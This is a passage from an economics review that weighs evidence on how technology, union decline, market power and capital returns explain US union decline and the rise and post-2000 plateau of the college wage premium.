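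Dinlersoz and Greenwood's simulation, with skill bias as the only cause, reproduces the rise and fall of union membership and the fall and rise of income inequality. The fit is less impressive than it looks because they chose the path of technology to match both series at the start, middle and end of the period. In their simulation, union decline adds almost nothing to inequality, since the union pay advantage applies to a small part of total pay and non-union wages rise as union wages fall. This contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues, who describe union decline as greatly amplifying the effect of technology on inequality.

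Their regressions, which provide better evidence, compare union density in 59 industries from 1983 to 1999 with the quality-adjusted price of the equipment and software each industry used. That price fell by about 60 per cent on average, and union density fell further in industries where the price fell most. The estimates imply that cheaper equipment alone would have cut average density from 23 per cent to 18 or 19. Actual density was about 15 per cent in 1999, so cheaper equipment accounts for between half and three fifths of the fall.

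The estimated effect of cheaper equipment on unions is probably too high. The regressions control for national trends such as part-time work, trade and migration to the South, so they cannot also include a separate effect for each year. Equipment became cheaper in every industry, so if employers everywhere also fought unions harder over these years, the regressions would attribute part of the resulting union decline to cheaper equipment.

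Acikgoz and Kaymak (2014), in *The rising skill premium and deunionization*, attribute about 40 per cent of the decline in unionisation to the rising skill premium, the extra pay of skilled workers. In their account, skilled workers leave unions and firms become reluctant to hire less productive workers at union wages. Pickens (2022), in *Deunionization and skills*, finds that a similar mechanism explains just over a fifth of the private-sector decline between 1984 and 2007. The skill premium fell after 2007 by Pickens's measure, which slowed the loss of members.

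Both estimates start from the skill premium, regardless of what raised it. If a lower minimum wage or weaker unions had already widened the gap, that widening would also count towards the 40 per cent. The estimates therefore measure how much inequality weakened unions, which equals the effect of technology only if technology caused the inequality.

### Inequality and support for unions

Biasi, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?*, tested that link directly, in three settings.

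In a survey, 182 experienced union organisers chose between two imaginary factories that both paid every worker $40 an hour. In the first, all the workers could earn $48 elsewhere. In the second, the average outside offer was also $48, but pipefitters could earn more and quality controllers less. Two thirds of the organisers preferred to organise the first factory. Only 37 per cent expected difficulty in getting its workers to agree on a pay scale, compared with 84 per cent for the second. They were also more likely to propose separate unions for each kind of worker in the second factory.

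The second setting was Wisconsin, where a 2011 law ended collective bargaining over teachers' pay scales. Between 2010 and 2016, the spread of pay among teachers with the same education and experience rose by 65 per cent in areas where many school districts competed for teachers, but hardly changed where few did. Union revenue per teacher had been moving in parallel in the two kinds of area, but three years after the reform the gap between them was 58 per cent. Teachers whose pay had risen most stopped paying dues, as the 2001 model predicts. Because the law weakened unions across the state, comparing areas within Wisconsin is much more informative than comparing the state before and after the law.

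In the third setting, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, Biasi and colleagues showed union members a report on pay differences among writers. The share who saw a lack of solidarity over the union's demands rose from 9 to 23 per cent, with most of the increase coming from writers with many credits.

In all three settings, a 10 per cent increase in inequality reduces union support by one to two per cent. Applied to the growth of pay gaps within industries and occupations, this accounts for 5 to 7 per cent of the fall in union membership since 1980. Biasi and colleagues have the best evidence that the mechanism exists, and the smallest estimate of its importance:

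| Study | Cause of union decline | Period | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinlersoz and Greenwood | Cheaper equipment and software | 1983–99 | half to three fifths |
| Acikgoz and Kaymak | Rising skill premium | about 50 years | about 40% |
| Pickens | Rising skill premium | 1984–2007 | just over 20% |
| Biasi and colleagues | Wider pay gaps within industries and occupations | since 1980 | 5–7% |

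Part of the difference probably arises because the last estimate covers only workers' support for unions and leaves out union jobs lost to automation.

The share of union decline that technology caused makes little difference to the explanation of the college premium. Estimates of what union decline added to the men's premium range from about three to nine log points. If technology caused 40 per cent of the decline, it accounts for between one and four of the points otherwise credited to institutions, a small part of the total rise of 21.

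### Objections from the record of union pay and membership

In the mill example, the unskilled worker's gain from the union shrinks from $1.20 to nothing before the union collapses. Farber and colleagues, however, found that the union pay advantage was roughly steady from 1936 on. Stansbury and Summers find that it has shrunk since 1982, but most of it survived. A defender of the model could reply that the weakest unions disappear first, which keeps the average steady even as each union's advantage shrinks. That may be true, but the model would then no longer predict a falling average advantage, which is its most testable prediction.

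The steady advantage also suggests that unions win money from employers as well as redistributing pay among members. If the mill's union won $2 an hour for everyone out of profits and let skilled members keep the full value of their output, the skilled members would earn $26 and stay until software firms paid $32. A union with a share of profits can therefore survive more skill bias than the model implies.

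The argument that technology led skilled members to leave first also implies that the remaining unions should have become less skilled. Farber and colleagues instead find that union households have caught up with others in schooling since about 1960. Government unions account for only part of this, since most of the change remains even without households that have a public-sector or manufacturing worker. Dinlersoz and Greenwood's model fits this evidence better, because in it technology removes the unskilled jobs in which unions had been strongest.

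The timing also means that graduates' rising relative pay can explain, at most, the decline of unions after 1980. By Dinlersoz and Greenwood's figures, private-sector union density had already fallen from roughly 40 per cent in the mid-1950s to under 25 per cent in 1973. The college premium was no higher in 1980 than in 1960, so rising graduate pay cannot have been drawing skilled workers out of unions in those years. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that inequality came first, because men's overall wage inequality began to grow in the early 1970s while total union density held up until the 1980s, but the growth of government unions had masked the private-sector decline in that total.

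Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim that technology alone weakened the unions. They accept that President Reagan's response to the air traffic controllers' strike hurt unions, but cite evidence that organising had begun to fall before then. They also cite research in which the movement of jobs between industries explains only a fraction of the unions' decline, whereas Western and Rosenfeld attribute the largest part to it.

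Industry change is hard to separate from technology. Dinlersoz and Greenwood list the 20 occupations whose employment shrank fastest between 1983 and 2002, many of them machine operators. On average, 36 per cent of workers in these occupations were union members in 1983, compared with 21 per cent in the 20 fastest-growing occupations. Both automation and imports can shrink such occupations.

American law makes any such shift more damaging to unions. Organisers in the United States have to win each workplace separately, often against the employer's resistance, whereas in most rich countries a contract can cover a whole industry, as Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer (2025) explain in *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure*. Union density therefore falls whenever unionised workplaces close faster than organisers can win new ones, even if no skilled worker chooses to leave a union.

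### Automation and jobs that pay rents

Automation could also take away what unions had won. In an extension of their task framework, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay rents, because a machine saves the whole wage, including the part above what the worker could earn elsewhere.

A firm might employ a welder who earns $30 an hour under a union contract but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a cleaner who earns $20 and could earn the same elsewhere. If a machine can do either job for $25 an hour, the firm replaces the welder and keeps the cleaner. The welder moves to a $20 job, a union position disappears and the firm's profit rises by $5 an hour. In the data this looks just like a loss of bargaining power, since union density, workers' rents and the labour share all fall while profits rise. The economy as a whole is worse off, because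 it spends $25 an hour on a machine to replace a worker whose other job pays $20.

Both technology and the union contributed to the welder's loss. Without the machine the welder would have kept the job, but the firm would not have bought the machine if welders had earned $24 instead of the higher union wage. How much of the $10 loss is attributed to each depends on which one the economist removes first, just as the shares changed when DiNardo and colleagues changed the order of their decomposition.

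Employment data can help distinguish automation from weaker bargaining as a cause of falling wages. If a union loses strength and wages drop, the firm should keep its welders, or hire more, at lower pay. If the firm automates, the welding jobs disappear. The number of routine manufacturing jobs fell, which supports the automation explanation, but the pay advantage of large firms also fell for the workers who remained, which automation alone does not explain.

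Föll and Hartmann's *A Joint Theory of Polarization and Deunionization?* also links the loss of routine jobs to union decline. In its model, demand shifts from mid-paid occupations to low- and high-skill ones, which weakens unions' bargaining position and makes coverage less attractive to workers.

### Similar technology under different institutions

Other rich countries could buy the same computers and machine tools as the United States, so if technology alone had weakened unions and widened pay gaps, it should have done so there too. Between 1970 and 1985 union density rose in Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Belgium, and held steady in Germany, France, Canada and several other countries. Acemoglu and colleagues report that wage inequality rose sharply only in Britain and the United States over this period, with moderate increases in Canada and Australia. In the 1980s union density among British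 men fell from 54 to 38 per cent, while the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th rose from 2.4 to 3.1.

Canada is the most useful comparison because its unions also organise workplace by workplace. Union density fell relatively little there, and the decline started about five years after inequality began to rise. The timing fits the claim that inequality came first, but the small size of the decline also shows that American technology did not have to cause a collapse in membership like the one in the US, even under a broadly similar bargaining system.

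Dinlersoz and Greenwood reply that union density eventually fell in most rich countries, often from the early 1980s, when computers were spreading. In a small sample of countries, they find that membership tended to be lower where equipment had become cheaper. But union membership abroad is a poor measure of how contracts affect pay. In France only about 11 per cent of workers belong to a union, yet nearly all are covered by a collective agreement, because the government extends industry contracts to firms that never signed them. Technology might therefore lead skilled French workers to leave their unions without removing the pay floors in those agreements.

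Jäger and colleagues compare 18 European and North American economies. Collective bargaining contracts cover 12 per cent of workers in the United States, against an average of 62 per cent across the countries they chart. The variance of log wages is clearly lower where coverage is higher. For each country, they also estimate which workers are covered and how contracts change those workers' pay. The direct effect on covered workers explains little of the relation between coverage and inequality.

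Two explanations remain for why countries with high bargaining coverage have less inequality. Contracts may also compress the pay of workers they do not cover, or inequality may be lower for other reasons, such as the welfare state or the parties in power. Jäger and colleagues say that choosing between these explanations requires better evidence on spillovers. The small estimated effects on non-members in the American state panel do not settle the question, because an industry contract in France works quite differently from a single unionised plant in Ohio.

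Changes within one country give more convincing evidence, because much else stays the same. Jäger and colleagues cite a study of Portugal, which stopped extending industry agreements during the debt crisis of 2011. The study found that the extensions had narrowed pay gaps at the bottom of the wage scale and reduced employment. A study of Denmark found that pay gaps had been narrower when bargaining was more centralised. Both studies show that bargaining rules affect the spread of pay, but neither measures the gap between graduates and other workers.

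International comparisons cannot hold technology constant, because institutions influence which technology firms adopt. An employer facing a high wage floor may automate the job or train the worker to be worth the wage. If a high floor leaves some low-skilled workers without jobs, measured wage inequality falls because wage surveys exclude them. Countries also produced graduates at different rates, which would have made their college wage premiums diverge even under identical institutions.

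## Does the rising return to capital favour one account?

A firm can gain $5 an hour by replacing a $30-an-hour welder with a machine that costs $25 an hour, by cutting the welder's pay to $25, or by charging $5 more for the work because it faces fewer competitors. Stansbury and Summers treat higher profits as evidence that workers have lost power, but profits would rise in all three cases. To tell the causes apart, economists need to know which measure of profit has risen and what else changed with it.

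### Three measures of the return

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, gives the example of a firm that uses office space worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. Each year these assets must earn what the owners' money could earn elsewhere, plus enough to cover wear and falling resale prices. That comes to 5 per cent of the value of the office space and 41 per cent of the value of the laptops, which soon become worthless. The firm's capital therefore costs $72,700 a year. Its value added, meaning sales minus materials, is $500,000, and it pays its employees $360,000, so $140,000 is left for the owners. Three measures follow, with both rates stated before subtracting depreciation:

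- The observed average return is $140,000 divided by the $950,000 of capital, or 14.7 per cent.
- The required return is $72,700 divided by $950,000, or 7.7 per cent.
- Pure profit is the remaining $67,300, and the pure profit share is 13 per cent of value added.

Pure profit, the return above what investors require, is the owners' rent. This rent grows if the average return rises while the required return falls, but not if the average return rises because business has become riskier and investors demand more.

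Firms do not report a required return, so Barkai estimated one for US non-financial companies from 1984 to 2014. The estimate combines the interest rate on company debt with a return on shares, set at the yield on ten-year government bonds plus 5 percentage points, then adds depreciation, subtracts the expected rise in the price of capital goods and adjusts for tax. Falling interest rates lowered the required return from 18.9 to 13.3 per cent, and capital costs fell from 32 to 25 per cent of value added. The labour share fell too, so pure profits rose from −5.6 to 7.9 per cent of value added. The increase was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 per employee. These figures imply that the average return before depreciation rose only from about 15.6 to 17.5 per cent, so most of the new pure profit comes from the fall in the required return.

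These estimates are hard to reconcile with any account in which firms simply replaced workers with machines, because such firms should spend more on capital for each dollar of wages. Spending on capital instead fell from 49 cents per dollar of wages in 1984 to 42 cents in 2014. Barkai attributes this to weaker competition, and finds that the labour share fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated. But pure profit is calculated as what remains after labour and capital costs, so lower wages raise it just as higher prices do.

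The starting year affects the estimated trends. Real interest rates peaked in 1984, and the negative profit share for that year suggests that the method overstates the return investors then required. Bobrov and Traina (2023), in *The Beginning of the Trend*, calculate that the cost of capital was 7 percentage points lower in 1980 than in 1984, and the pure profit share 4 points higher. Starting in 1980 instead of 1984 removes more than a third of the downward trend in the cost of capital, but only about 14 per cent of the upward trend in profits. They estimate that the profit share reached a record 15 per cent in 2021 and 2022.

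The longer history is a stronger objection. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, applied a similar calculation to the whole private economy from 1960 and found that the profit share was higher in the 1960s and 1970s than it is now. Their shorter article, *What to do with missing payments to factors of production*, describes how the share collapsed around 1980 and then slowly recovered. Pure profits on this measure were therefore high when unions were strong and fell sharply just as the college premium began its steepest rise. Jacobo's profitability series, which moves with the premium, measures average profits instead.

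Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that the residual is profit, because it moves almost exactly opposite to the real interest rate. It could instead be the return on capital that official statistics miss, such as brands and know-how. But that missing capital would have had to be worth nearly 60 per cent of the whole capital stock before 1970. Barkai also finds that such capital, as best it can be measured, explains only 1 percentage point of the 13.5-point rise in the profit share. To explain half of the rise, the missing capital would have to be worth at least $22 trillion, over 50 per cent more than all the capital in the official figures.

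Karabarbounis and Neiman prefer the explanation that firms' required return did not follow bond yields down. If the entire residual is a normal return on capital, the required return has stayed between roughly 5 and 10 per cent for half a century, and rose between the 1980s and the 2000s. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why it departed from bond yields. A higher reward for risk would be one reason, but Barkai finds that even if the reward investors demand for holding shares had risen by 3 points, the pure profit share would still have risen by 10 points.

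Evidence from companies partly supports Karabarbounis and Neiman. In the NBER paper *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber estimate that when a firm's cost of capital changes by one percentage point, the firm changes the return it demands from new projects by only 0.25 points. They find that the gap between the two rates has widened, which can account for weak investment in recent decades, and they attribute changes in the gap to firms' market power and risk. But if investors would have accepted a lower return than the firm demanded, the difference is still a rent for the owners.

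Hasenzagl and Pérez (2023), in *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share*, add up the profits of listed firms instead of using national totals. They find that prices rose from 10 per cent above marginal cost in 1970 to 23 per cent in 2020, but that pure profits stayed at 18 per cent of GDP. Rising fixed costs, such as research, advertising and software, absorbed the extra revenue.

Estimates of the observed average return also disagree, though by less. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, report three measures for US business that each rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. *Profit Puzzles* (2022) finds that profit per unit of capital has been flat for the whole economy since the 1980s and has fallen at listed firms. Profits look stronger as a share of sales. *The Effects of the Pandemic on Market Power and Profitability* (2023) finds that listed firms' profits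 were 17.6 per cent of sales in 2016 and a record 21.6 per cent in 2021. The last two papers' findings can both be true if capital has grown faster than sales.

### What each cause predicts

The safest conclusion is that the average return to capital held steady or rose a little while market interest rates fell. The table shows the long-run effect of each possible cause acting alone, and the last column gives the prediction that best distinguishes that cause from the others.

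| Cause | Observed average return to capital | Labour share | Capital relative to output | College premium | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Rises, if savers need a higher return to supply more capital | Falls | Rises | Rises, if machines replace mainly workers without degrees | Capital costs take a larger share of output |
| Cheaper equipment | Little lasting change | Rises or falls, depending on how easily equipment replaces each kind of worker | Rises in quantity | Rises | The premium rises without a higher return |
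| Market power | Rises | Falls | Falls | Unchanged if firms are alike | Pay falls for both groups, and firms hire less |
| Lost worker power | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises, if workers without degrees lose more | Pay falls, but firms hire more |

Cheaper equipment has little lasting effect on the return to capital because firms keep buying it until it earns no more than other investments, a condition that Krusell and colleagues build into their model. Market power raises returns and reduces investment. In *Equity Prices Market Power and Optimal Corporate Tax Policy*, Gonzalez, Montecino and Stiglitz (2025) explain that the shares of firms with market power are worth more than the firms' buildings and machines. Households buy these shares with savings that could otherwise have paid for new capital, so the return on shares rises and capital per worker falls.

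Automation, market power and lost worker power all predict the same changes in the return to capital and the labour share, so those two measures cannot distinguish them. The capital-output ratio is more useful, because market power or lost worker power alone should have lowered it. Dividing Barkai's capital share by the required return gives a capital stock worth about 1.7 times a year's value added in 1984 and 1.9 times in 2014, an increase of 11 per cent. Moll and colleagues put the rise since 1980 at about 15 per cent. Automation, cheaper equipment or lower interest rates must therefore have outweighed any effect of market power or lost worker power.

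But lower interest rates should have raised the ratio of capital to output by much more. Barkai estimates that the required return fell from 18.9 to 13.3 per cent, so firms needed 42 per cent more capital relative to output just to keep capital's share of income constant. Market power, workers' weaker bargaining power and firms' reluctance to lower the return they demand could each have held investment back. Unless the required return fell much less than that, the figures fit a mixture of these causes better than any one of them.

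### Automation and the return to wealth

In textbook models of growth, automation cannot raise the return to capital for long. A higher return makes households save more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down to the rate at which households discount the future. Most of the gain from new machines then goes to wages.

Moll and colleagues change one assumption, which is that fortunes last. In their model, some households lose everything they have accumulated each year, for instance because an heir spends it. New savers are always replacing lost fortunes, so saving never catches up completely. In the long run,

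return to wealth − discount rate = p × s × net capital share

where p is the proportion of households that lose their wealth each year, s measures how strongly households resist putting off consumption, and the net capital share is the part of income that goes to capital after depreciation. Suppose p is 0.04 and s is 2. If automation raises the net capital share from 0.2 to 0.3, the return rises permanently by 0.8 percentage points. Because owners keep part of the gain, the workers whom machines replace are more likely to suffer a lasting fall in real pay.

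To check this against the data, Moll and colleagues examined the return rich households earn on their wealth. These households hold about $1.30 of business capital for each dollar of wealth and borrow the other 30 cents, so they benefit when interest rates fall. If the return on business capital rises by half a percentage point and the borrowing rate falls by two points, the return on their wealth rises by 1.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.25 points. Estimates of the actual increase since 1980 range from 0.5 to 2 points.

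They then simulated the automation of routine jobs between 1980 and 2014. They divided workers into 100 groups by wage and assigned more automation to groups that earned a larger share of their pay from routine jobs. They also assumed that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share and that automating a task cut its cost by 30 per cent. In the simulation, real wages fall for everyone below the 80th percentile, by as much as 10 per cent at the 25th, and rise by 7 per cent at the 95th. The gap between the 25th and 95th percentiles therefore widens by about 17 log points. Income including profits and interest rises by 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent of households. The simulation accounts for about three quarters of the estimated growth in income inequality at the very top.

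Moll and colleagues' model does not separate workers by schooling, so it gives no figure for the college premium. It also cannot test whether automation caused the fall in the labour share, because it assumes that automation did. Moll and colleagues say that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would affect returns and top wealth exactly as automation does, if they changed owners' after-tax share of income by the same amount. Only the effects on wage gaps and investment would differ. Their result shows that a rising return to capital is consistent with a purely technological cause, which weakens the claim that profits prove a loss of worker power, but it does not show that technology was responsible.

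### How much market power adds to the premium

Market power could widen pay gaps as well as raise profits. Deb, Eeckhout and colleagues (2024), in *Market Power and Wage Inequality*, added it to the canonical model by letting a small number of firms compete in each market, both for customers and for workers. Each firm has a markup and also a markdown, the ratio of what an extra worker adds to revenue to what that worker is paid. With a markdown of 1.42, a worker who brings in $14.20 earns $10. At any one workplace,

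ln(high-skilled pay / low-skilled pay) = ln(markdown on low-skilled / markdown on high-skilled) + [(σ − 1)/σ] × ln(relative productivity) − (1/σ) × ln(relative employment)

The last two terms represent the race between technology and supply. The markup does not appear, because a firm that restricts output to keep its price high needs fewer workers of both kinds. Market power changes the pay gap within a workplace only if employers can push down low-skilled pay by more than high-skilled pay. Moreno and Petrakis (2024) show in *General Equilibrium, Welfare and Policy when Firms have Market Power* that when all firms are alike, market power lowers wages and the labour share but leaves the skill premium unchanged.

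Deb and colleagues used Census Bureau records of revenue, jobs and pay at individual workplaces from 1997 to 2016, with data on workers' schooling from 20 states. Their high-skilled group includes everyone with at least some college, so their premium differs slightly from the college premium. To estimate how easily workers switch employers, they used changes in state taxes on companies, which alter how many people employers want to hire. They found that low-skilled workers move slightly less easily between markets, so a fall in competition hurts them more.

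No data set records which firms compete with each other, so Deb and colleagues sorted workplaces into markets at random within each industry. They then asked how many competing firms per market would produce the observed ratio of revenue to wages. They set the number at 16 for 1997, and the data for 2016 implied 4. The table shows the effect in their model of changing only one feature of the 1997 economy to its 2016 value.

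| Change to the 1997 economy | High-skilled pay as a multiple of low-skilled pay | Share of the modelled rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.468 | 0% |
| Fewer competing firms | 1.480 | 8% |
| Technology of 2016 | 1.934 | 269% |
| Labour supply of 2016 | 1.242 | −129% |
| All three | 1.642 | 100% |

The separate shares do not add up to 100 because the changes affect one another. The fall in the number of competitors adds about 1 log point to a modelled rise of 11 in the wage premium. It has a far larger effect on the level of pay, lowering high-skilled wages by 11.3 per cent and low-skilled wages by 12.2 per cent. Market power in this model transfers a great deal of income from workers to owners but reduces both groups' wages by nearly the same proportion.

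Even the 8 per cent may be too high. The model holds constant the weight of labour in production, so if automation reduced that weight, the resulting fall in wages relative to revenue would be counted as a loss of competition. The estimated markups are also very large. They put prices 116 per cent above marginal cost in 2016, whereas Hasenzagl and Pérez find 23 per cent in 2020. The share attributed to technology is just as uncertain, because the model leaves out unions. Deb and colleagues note that the effect of declining union membership would probably appear either as technology or as a change in how easily workers switch jobs. The study also begins in 1997, after most of the rise in the premium.

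### Do profits reach skilled workers?

Profits could still raise the college premium if firms passed part of them on to graduates. *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar, uses US tax records to compare firms whose patent applications were initially allowed with firms whose applications were initially rejected. When the patent was likely to be valuable, approval raised both the firm's productivity and its workers' pay. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the earnings distribution. Employees who had been at the firm since the application gained about twice as much as the average, while pay for new recruits did not change.

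This is strong evidence that firms share rents with the employees who are hardest to replace, many of whom are graduates. If Barkai's 13.5-point rise in the pure profit share is what owners kept after giving workers 30 cents of each dollar of rents, workers would have received 5.8 per cent of value added. If all of that went to graduates, and their pay would otherwise have been 25 per cent of value added, it would have raised their pay by 23 per cent, or 21 log points, which is most of the rise in the premium between 1979 and 1999.

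However, this calculation makes generous assumptions at every step. A patent creates new income that a firm can share, but when a union weakens, the added profit comes out of workers' pay. Barkai's period also runs to 2014, long after the premium had flattened. If the profit share never rose, as Hasenzagl and Pérez find, firms had no growing share of profit to pass on. Stansbury and Summers also estimate that graduates as a group lost rents.

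Executives are the graduates most likely to have gained, but they are too few to affect the premium much. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier found in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that chief executives' pay at large US companies rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, in line with the companies' market value. They argue that a talented manager is worth more to a larger firm. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001) that chief executives' pay also rose when profits increased for reasons beyond their control, such as a change in the oil price. Those pay rises look more like a rent than a reward for talent.

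The dispute matters for fairness but has little bearing on the college premium, because the premium is calculated from average log pay. If pay rose sixfold for one graduate in 200, the average for graduates would rise by only 0.9 log points, and surveys would show an even smaller rise.

Managers may have mattered more through their effect on other people's pay. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire followed firms in the United States and Denmark before and after they appointed a manager with a business degree. Within five years, wages were 6 per cent lower in the American firms and 3 per cent lower in the Danish ones. The labour share fell by 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. Output, investment and employment grew no faster than before, so the firms had not become more productive. Unlike other managers, those with business degrees did not share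 higher profits with their workers.

This is good evidence for part of the worker-power account, since a change in who runs the firm lowered pay with no sign of a change in technology. The effect on the college premium is probably small. If the proportion of Americans working under such managers rose by 20 percentage points, and only workers without degrees took the 6 per cent pay loss, the premium would rise by about 1.2 log points. It would rise by less if graduates' pay fell too.

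## Why the premium stopped rising after 2000

The college premium rose by about 24 log points between 1979 and 1999, but by only about two over the next 23 years. Katz and Murphy fitted the canonical model to data ending in 1987, and the early estimates for unions and the minimum wage cover years no later than 1993. Economists can therefore test both accounts on data from after 2000, which they did not use to build either one.

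### What each account predicted

The table compares the suspected causes before and after 2000. The dates vary because the sources do.

| Series | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| College premium | +24 log points (1979–99) | +2 log points (2000–23) |
| Relative supply of graduates | +2.3% a year (1980–2005) | +2.4% a year (2000–25) |
| Union density | −10 points (1979–99) | −3 points (2000–25) |
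| Real federal minimum wage | −33% (1979–89) | −30% (2009–23) |
| Workers' rents, share of net value added | −2.8 points (1986–96) | −0.3 points (2006–16) |

The later supply figure is based on the labour force aged 25 and over. McKay reports that graduates' share of it rose from 31 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in January 2025, so the ratio of graduates to everyone else rose from 0.45 to 0.82, or 60 log points. Goldin and Katz measured supply differently for the earlier period, but the two growth rates are so close that a sudden glut of graduates probably doesn't explain the plateau.

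In the canonical model, a flat premium means that demand for graduates grew as fast as supply, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Demand must therefore have kept growing, but its growth slowed from about 3.7 per cent a year to about 2.4 per cent, which contradicts the steady-demand hypothesis.

Union decline can help explain why the premium stopped rising, because union density fell much more slowly after 2000. On Farber and colleagues' state estimate, the fall after 2000 should have added less than one log point to the premium, and on their national estimate, three to four. The actual gain was between these figures. But on the same estimates, union decline accounts for only two to 11 of the 24 log points the premium gained before 2000, so its slowdown explains at most about a third of the difference between the two periods.

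The federal minimum wage lost nearly as much of its real value after 2009 as it had in the 1980s, yet the premium did not rise. Many states raised their own minimums in the later period, so the federal rate overstates the loss. Vogel (2022), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions*, accounts for this by using state as well as national data. Vogel adds the minimum wage, unemployment and employers' power to set pay to the canonical model, and finds that the minimum wage improves its predictions for years outside the original sample. Katz notes that this addition shrinks the apparent slowdown in demand since the 1990s. Vogel's results are hard to reconcile with Autor and colleagues' finding that the minimum wage affects the premium only among less experienced workers.

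Bobrov and Traina's pure profit share reached a record in 2021 and 2022 while the premium stayed flat, although the account based on profits predicted that the two would keep rising together. Profit per unit of capital was flat after 2000, but it had been flat since the 1980s, when the premium was climbing. Stansbury and Summers's estimates of workers' rents fit the plateau better, since most of the fall in rents had happened by 2006. They fit the start of the rise badly, because rents did not fall between 1982 and 1986, when the premium was growing fast.

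### Slower demand and easier substitution

Bengali and colleagues used annual data from 1961 to 2023 to study how much of the plateau came from supply and how much from demand. They extended Card and Lemieux's model, which divided workers by age, and also divided them by sex, making 16 groups. They added sex because women's share of college-educated labour had grown from under 40 per cent in the early 1960s to about half. By around 2010, college-educated women were supplying more labour than high-school women, and by 2023 they were supplying almost 50 per cent more.

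In their model, a group's premium depends on the relative supply of graduates in the whole economy, the group's own relative supply, and a time trend that represents demand. They first fitted it separately to the years before and after Card and Lemieux's data end:

| Estimate | 1961–96 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the premium if supply stays constant (log points) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of 1 per cent more relative supply (log points) | −0.40 | −0.17 |
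| Implied elasticity of substitution | 2.5 | 6.0 |

If relative supply grows by 2.4 per cent a year, the early estimates imply that the premium rises by about 1.0 log point a year (2.0 − 0.96). The later estimates imply a rise of 0.1 a year (0.5 − 0.41), close to a plateau. When Bengali and colleagues extended the early model to 2023, its prediction was about 25 log points too high.

Easier substitution between graduates and high-school workers lowers the premium while graduates are scarce, because employers can use high-school workers instead. Bengali and colleagues therefore count it as part of the slowdown in demand. But it also makes the premium less sensitive to further growth in the supply of graduates. If the trend had slowed but supply had kept its earlier effect, the premium would have fallen by about 0.5 log points a year. On these figures, the slower trend ended the premium's rise,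 and easier substitution kept it from falling.

The preferred version covers all 62 years and lets both the trend and the elasticity change gradually. It splits each year's change in the premium into a demand part and a supply part. Demand raised the premium at a steady pace until about the mid-1980s and more slowly after that, then lowered it from around 2010. Supply held the premium down most before the 1980s and less in each later decade.

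The last part of this decomposition is unreliable. After about 2005 the estimates imply that more graduates raised the premium, which contradicts the model, and Bengali and colleagues put little weight on that result. But the supply and demand effects have to add up to the actual change in the premium, so if supply did not raise it after 2005, demand did not lower it by as much as they estimate. The slowdown in demand is well supported, because it also appears when they fit the two periods separately, but the outright fall in demand since 2010 is not well supported.

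Job advertisements provide a check that does not depend on the model. According to McKay, there were 1.2 online postings that required a degree for every one that did not in 2010, and 0.6 in 2020. Some of this fall may have occurred because warehouses and restaurants moved their recruitment online later than offices did.

Card and Lemieux's central idea, that graduates earn less where they are more plentiful, is one part of the supply-and-demand model that still holds in data collected long after they published it. In both periods, a 10 per cent rise in a group's own relative supply lowered its premium by 0.8 to 0.9 log points compared with other groups.

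### Why demand might have slowed

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for cognitive work began to fall around 2000 because firms had finished building much of what they needed. In their model, cognitive work builds up a stock, such as a firm's computer systems. Suppose a firm wants 100 systems that each last ten years. If it builds them over five years, it needs enough skilled staff to produce 20 a year. Once it has all 100, it needs to replace only ten a year, so it can halve that staff while using more computing than ever.

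Graduates who would have built the systems then take lower-skilled jobs, displacing people without degrees, some of whom stop working. This pushes down pay in both groups, so the gap between them can stay flat even as demand for graduates' skills falls. The published version, *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016), adds that jobs created by the housing boom partly hid this process until 2008.

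*Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* (Valletta, 2018) compares this explanation with polarisation, the loss of mid-paid jobs to automation and outsourcing. Some graduates held such jobs, so polarisation could have slowed their pay growth too. The table shows when the premium stopped rising. It gives Valletta's estimates of the change in hourly pay relative to high-school graduates, in log points, adjusted for age, sex, race, marital status and region.

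| Period | Bachelor's degree only | Postgraduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–90 | +13.2 | +17.0 |
| 1990–2000 | +4.9 | +9.5 |
| 2000–10 | +2.4 | +7.9 |
| 2010–15 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

Valletta's findings fit both explanations for the slowdown, polarisation and graduates competing for less skilled jobs. Polarisation alone should slow the premium by moving graduates between broad types of occupation and changing what those occupations pay. Competition for less skilled jobs should also flatten the premium within each type. Valletta finds that movement between occupations mattered mainly for people who stopped at a bachelor's degree, and that a substantial part of the flattening happened within occupations.

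That supports Beaudry and colleagues, but the timing does not fit perfectly. Growth in the bachelor's premium had already fallen by more than half in the 1990s, when firms were investing heavily in computers and, according to their theory, should have been competing hardest for graduates. The postgraduate premium fits better, since it kept rising for years after the bachelor's premium had nearly stopped growing.

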